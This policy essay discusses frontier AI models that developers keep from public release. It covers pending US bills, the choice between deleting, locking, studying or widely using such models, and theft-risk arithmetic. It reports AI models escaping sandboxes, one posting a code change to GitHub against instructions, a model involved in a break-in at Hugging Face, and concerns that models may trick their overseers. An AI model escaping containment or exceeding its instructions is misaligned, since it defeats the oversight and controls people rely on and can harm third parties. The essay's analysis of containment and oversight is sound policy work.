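In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That requirement alone would not affect a model the company never meant to release.

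The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would intervene most directly in companies' internal work. It would place government evaluators inside AI developers and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If that liability covers models in internal testing, a company like Hugging Face would have a clearer legal claim after a break-in by one. Government evaluators could also see models that no public report mentions, and unlike METR's team at Anthropic, they would not need the company's invitation. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028.

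An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, takes a riskier approach to the same problem. Kwon and Casper explain that it would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. The bill would ban developers from deploying a model unless they comply, but it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would give the department little leverage over an internal model.

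If the department obtained the weights, it would hold another complete copy of a model that the developer had judged too dangerous to release, and would have to protect it at least as well as the developer does. Evaluators inside the company can run the same tests without another copy. They would add a few insiders, but if they worked through the company's restricted interfaces, none of them would need access that would let them take the weights.

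## Locked storage, restricted study and company-wide use compared

A developer that withholds a model from release still has to decide what to do with it. It can delete the weights, lock them away unused, let a small team study the model in a secured environment, or let the whole company use it. It can also reconsider and release the model.

### The five choices

| Choice | Who has access | Where the weights are | What the company can still learn | What it loses |
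|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nobody | Nowhere, if staff find every copy | Only what its records already show | The model and what it cost to train |
| Lock away | A few keyholders | One or two encrypted copies in storage | Nothing until someone unlocks it | Research on the model, and work with it, in the meantime |
| Restricted study | Perhaps a dozen people and their agents | A few copies on isolated machines | What the model can do, how it misbehaves and how it works inside | Everyday use, and the failures that only varied work reveals |
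| Company-wide use | Thousands of employees and their agents | Many running copies on connected networks | How the model behaves in real work | The chance to keep it on a closed network |
| Release | Staff, agents and possibly millions of customers | Copies in many data centres, some of which other companies may run | How the public uses and misuses it | Control over who uses it and for what |

Only deletion ends the risk that someone will steal the weights, and it works only if the company finds every copy. OpenAI discovered another snapshot from its July research model's family six days after it had locked the weights. If the company has encrypted all its copies with one key, it can instead destroy the key, which makes every copy useless, even those that nobody remembers.

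Deleting the model leaves the know-how intact, so staff or a thief could train a similar one. Deletion also destroys evidence. If OpenAI had deleted the research model, no investigator could rerun the July tasks on it.

Locking the weights away, as OpenAI (2026) did, keeps that possibility open. While nobody is running the model, every copy of its weights can stay encrypted. The company can also split the encryption key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance each year of getting each share, the chance of getting at least three in the same year is about 1 in 100,000. The company would have to replace the shares regularly, or an attacker could collect them over several years.

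The safety of restricted study depends on the machines the team works on. Few employees used OpenAI's research model, but its agents still got out of their sandbox. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can...* (Faisal, 2026) describes another OpenAI model, trained for long tasks, that spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox. It then proposed a code change publicly on GitHub, although its instructions were to post results only to Slack. Anthropic has disconnected its internal tests from the live internet until it is confident it would notice a model working around its restrictions.

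With company-wide use, one mistake can expose many models. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, report that in July 2025 an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Separate credentials for each withheld model would limit the damage from such a leak.

Release can mean offering the model as a hosted service or publishing its weights. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), Dario Amodei has argued that a developer who publishes weights can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models see this as a strength, because no single company can control who uses the model. If a developer considers a model dangerous, publishing its weights is certain to do the same harm as having them stolen, so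 the comparisons below assume that release means a hosted service.

### Why release can expose the weights more

A hosted service keeps the weights on servers that the developer or its partners control, but it usually needs many more servers than internal use does. In the earlier bandwidth example, the agents of 1,000 employees produced 100,000 tokens a second. If one running copy of the model can produce 10,000 tokens a second, ten copies are enough, and they fit easily in one data centre. A public service with a million agents running at the same speed would need 10,000 copies, probably in several data centres and perhaps on other companies' machines.

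Suppose company-wide use carries a 5% chance a year that the model is stolen, and each additional data centre adds an independent 1% chance. If release requires nine more data centres, the yearly chance rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.99^9, or 13.2%. Withholding a model may therefore reduce the risk of theft even if staff use it freely.

The number of sites and operators matters more than the number of copies, because servers in the same building usually share software and guards. The advantage also depends on how the company uses the model. Customers of a hosted service normally get only query access, whereas employees and their agents work on the company's own network, closer to the weights. If each of the 1,000 engineers ran ten agents, the company would need 100 copies and might have to use a second data centre.

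### A break-even rule

Wider access is worth having only if its extra value exceeds the rise in the probability of theft times the harm that a theft would do. If *V* is the extra value of company-wide use, *w* the chance of theft with company-wide use, *r* the chance with restricted study and *H* the harm, the condition is

*V* > (*w* − *r*) × *H*.

If the chance of theft is 1% a year under restricted study and 5% under company-wide use, the formula used earlier for breaches gives three-year chances of 1 − 0.99^3, or 3.0%, and 1 − 0.95^3, or 14.3%. The difference is 11.3 percentage points, so company-wide use must add value worth more than 11.3% of the harm from a theft. If a theft would do $10 billion of damage, that value must exceed $1.13 billion over the three years, or about $380 million a year.

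Whether company-wide use is worth that much depends on what staff would use instead. In the earlier example, switching engineers back to an older model slowed research by less than 3%. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on research, 3% is worth roughly $300 million, which is not quite enough to justify the risk. Under these assumptions, a model that sped up research by 10% would be worth about $1 billion a year, which is easily enough.

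The answer also depends on whose harm is counted. As Nevo argued, a company bears only a fraction of the damage a stolen model could do. If that fraction is a tenth, the company gains from wide use once the extra value exceeds $113 million over the three years. If the extra value is between $113 million and $1.13 billion, an executive who honestly applies the rule to the company's own accounts would choose wide use, even though the expected harm to everyone is greater than that value.

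### How the answer changes

Three changes to the example show which assumptions matter most.

| Assumption | Chance of theft with restricted study | Chance of theft with wider use | Extra value needed, as a share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years, as above | 3.0% | 14.3% | 11.3% |
| Rivals match the model after six months | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| One year of study improves security, then two years of wide use | 3.0% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
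| The model stays withheld for ten years | 9.6% | 40.1% | About 31% |

If rivals release an equally capable model after six months, and a stolen copy does no further harm from then on, only a theft in those six months matters. The extra value needed to justify wide use then falls from 11.3% of the harm to 2.0%. But the company also has only six months to earn that value, because afterwards its engineers could use the rival's model. The value needed per year of use is about 4% of the harm in both cases, so fast competition lowers the stakes but does little to change which choice is better.

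Others can catch up quickly. Stix and colleagues cite an Anthropic employee's statement that in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had a model that was just as capable.

The balance changes if the harm outlasts the benefit. A stolen copy lacks the outside filters that the rival's public model probably has, so criminals might still want it after the company's engineers have stopped needing the original. From then on, company-wide use adds risk and almost no value, so the company should lock the weights away or delete them.

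The harm from theft is probably greatest at the start. Delaney and Acharya point out that a foreign competitor who steals only released models stays months behind and would have to steal internal ones to catch up. That is a reason to restrict access most tightly in the first months, though staff are also keenest to try a new model then.

In the third row of the table, a small team studies the model for a year and uses what it learns to improve security. The yearly chance of theft under wide use then falls from 5% to 2.5%. Two years of wide use would have to add value worth 2.9% of the harm, compared with 7.7% without the improvement. However, the study might also show that the model is good at evading the company's controls, in which case the 5% estimate was too low.

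Part of this benefit could come from wide use instead, as it did with Mythos Preview. The full value of finding those problems counts in favor of wide use if a small team could not have found them. If a small team could have found them in a few more weeks, only the time saved counts in favor of wide use.

A long pause weakens the case for every form of access, because the risk of theft accumulates while the benefits of study tend to come early. If the chance of theft is 1% a year under restricted study and 0.1% a year in locked storage, ten years of study carry a 9.6% chance of theft, while one year of study followed by nine years in storage carries about 1.9%. The company would probably learn most of what it wanted to know in the first year, and could unlock the model again if someone invented a better way to study it.

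Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and estimates of the harm could differ by a factor of a hundred. The rule can still be used in reverse, to work out how much extra risk of theft a company can accept. If the company expects $1.5 billion of extra value over three years and thinks a theft would do $50 billion of damage, it can accept a rise of up to three percentage points in the probability of theft over that time. If the risk under restricted study is 1% a year, the risk under company-wide use would have to stay at about 2% a year or less. The security team can then discuss whether it can keep the risk that low, which is an easier question than whether wide use is "safe".

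Anyone who thinks a stolen model could cause a catastrophe that no benefit could outweigh would reject company-wide use, however much value it added. The same reasoning would also rule out restricted study and perhaps locked storage, so they should favour deleting the model or not training it at all.

### The dispute inside the companies

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, including employees. Some thought the companies should reserve future frontier models for internal use, others thought they should stop training new models entirely, and others believed researchers could solve the problem of controlling them. All spoke anonymously, and Mills does not say how many held each view. Faisal notes that neither company has announced a permanent end to public releases.

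People who would stop training argue that control is already failing inside the companies. Sources told Mills that the newest models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", and that many of the methods used so far would then stop working. If they are right, reserving such a model for internal use keeps it where containment has failed. Stopping training also prevents the creation of new weights, but the company still has to choose between the five options for the models it already has.

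Supporters of internal-only use can answer that it removes a large group of possible attackers, namely everyone who would otherwise have an account. The Anthropic spokesperson replied to Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Both points can be true, because internal use can be safer than release and still be too dangerous. A company could act on both by withholding a model from the public and restricting its staff's access too.

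Mills also describes a compromise in which companies would keep their strongest models internal and sell products for science, mathematics and business instead of access to the models. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that commercial motives alone might lead companies to do this, because they could earn more from what they build with a model than from selling access to it.

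The effect on security depends on the product. If a company sells a finished program or the design of a new drug, its customers never interact with the model. If it sells a research assistant that passes every question to the model, the weights have to be on servers that handle outside requests, much as they would be in an ordinary release.

Several employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety. Permanent internal use gives those executives sole control of the strongest models.

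### The case against permanent internal use

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues argue that lasting internal use could concentrate power without anyone outside noticing. They consider a company that uses its best model to automate AI research and keeps the improved models for itself. They assume that algorithms normally improve threefold each year, so that after a year developers need only a third of the computing power to train an equally good model. If automated researchers raised this to ninefold, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months, because 9^0.5 is 3.

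Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, though strictly it doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would mean a 27-fold improvement a year, with a year's progress made in four months. Anthropic reported that it had not yet doubled its speed of progress as of August 2026.

Because this progress would come from better software, outsiders would not see new data centres or unusual chip purchases, and without new products they could not test the models' abilities. A company could gain great economic power this way. Regulators might react too slowly, and workers would have little bargaining power against a company that hardly needed them.

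In the most extreme scenario, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the newest model and use it against an elected government. A conventional plot needs many people, any of whom might refuse or tell someone, but AI agents could do much of that work. Stix and colleagues present this as hypothetical, and nothing in the 2026 cases resembles it. The observation about secrecy has more support, since the public learned of Model 2 only because Anthropic chose to describe it.

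This argument conflicts with the usual advice for preventing theft. Stix and colleagues distinguish between access for the whole company, for selected teams and for a handful of people such as the leadership. Limiting access to a handful best protects the weights, but they warn that it leaves almost no accountability. A company that gave access only to its chief executive and ten researchers might score well on RAND's scale and still create the situation Stix and colleagues fear most.

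The best reply is that outsiders can oversee a model without being able to use it. Delaney and Acharya think keeping frontier models private has real advantages, and that the danger comes from leaving governments uninformed about them. Like METR, they compare AI developers to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. They want companies to tell the US government about their most capable internal models, including how they use and protect them.

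Another proposal is to use the time before release as an "adaptation buffer". Security firms, for example, could use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. This would help even if the company never released the model, because rivals will probably build an equivalent.

Public release would not remove the imbalance, because the developer would still have the helpful-only version, the next model in training and far more computing power than any customer. Governments could address the concern more directly through oversight, but for now they mostly don't. The reports that California requires every three months are summaries that nobody outside the company checks.

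After the July break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret" and called for broad access for defenders everywhere, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. Selective access, as in Project Glasswing, partly meets that call. But Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that it gives AI companies a new form of power, because they help decide which defenders get the best tools.

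A company can reduce the conflict between security and accountability by separating the people who use a model from those who supervise its use. Stix and colleagues recommend an internal team to manage each deployment, a board to oversee its decisions, and reports to selected government agencies. Supervisors need to know who used the model and for what, and they can learn this from logs without access to the weights. Twelve researchers could work with the model while a separate group read the logs, and that group could include outsiders such as METR's evaluators at Anthropic. This would hardly raise the chance of theft, though the logs would need protection too.

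### Access in grades

Many designs fall between restricted study and company-wide use. Hurel and colleagues developed theirs for outside evaluators through three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with support from Google. They define three levels of access, AL1 (black-box), AL2 (grey-box) and AL3 (white-box), and rate how much each level contributes to each threat. Some of their ratings are below, with a dash where they did not consider the threat applicable.

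| What a tester can reach | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Access that outlasts the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | Medium |
| The model's internals, to read | High | Medium | – | – |
| The model's internals, to change | Medium | – | High | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | – |
| The servers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

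A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that an attack is likely, so a company can't use these ratings in the break-even rule. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some are debatable. For example, servers get only a medium rating for theft, although any machine that runs a model has to hold its weights.

Still, developers can use these differences to match access to the question being studied. A tester who only reads activations can't plant a hidden flaw in the model, and one who studies the training data may learn how to build a similar model without seeing the weights. An evaluator might start with queries alone and, if the model's answers seemed to conceal something, get permission to read activations for two weeks inside a secure enclave that no data can leave. Hurel and colleagues propose that testers log in with hardware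 keys, that their credentials expire automatically, and that developers record and review each session.

Expiring credentials could allow many people to study a model without all of them having access at once. If 50 researchers each have weight access for two weeks a year, that equals about two people with access all year. Assuming, as before, a 0.1% chance of a breach per person per year, the yearly chance of a breach would be about 0.2%, compared with 4.9% if all 50 had access all year. This works against accidents and attackers who happen to compromise someone's account. It works less well against a spy, who can wait for the two weeks when access is active.

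These controls depend on the weights staying with the developer. In 2023 Meta gave copies of its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Vetting the recipients did not prevent the leak, because anyone with a copy could share it.

The US government may already have designed something similar for companies' own staff. According to Fortune (2026), its framework for reviewing new models before release reportedly includes a 30-day period when models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of all access and limits on employees' use. These rules would resemble restricted study, but the government has not published the framework. The review also might not cover a model that a company never intended to release.

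Rules for other dangerous products could fill that gap. Stix and colleagues describe how a US manufacturer that wants to test-market a new chemical must first show the Environmental Protection Agency that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk. It must also state the maximum quantity it will make and how many people will be exposed, and stay within those figures.

A permit for a withheld model could limit which people and AI agents may use it and what copies may be made. US rules on dangerous biological agents cover possession as well as use, so a comparable rule for AI would also apply to weights in locked storage. A company that wanted to move from restricted study to company-wide use would have to apply for a wider permit and show what the study had found.
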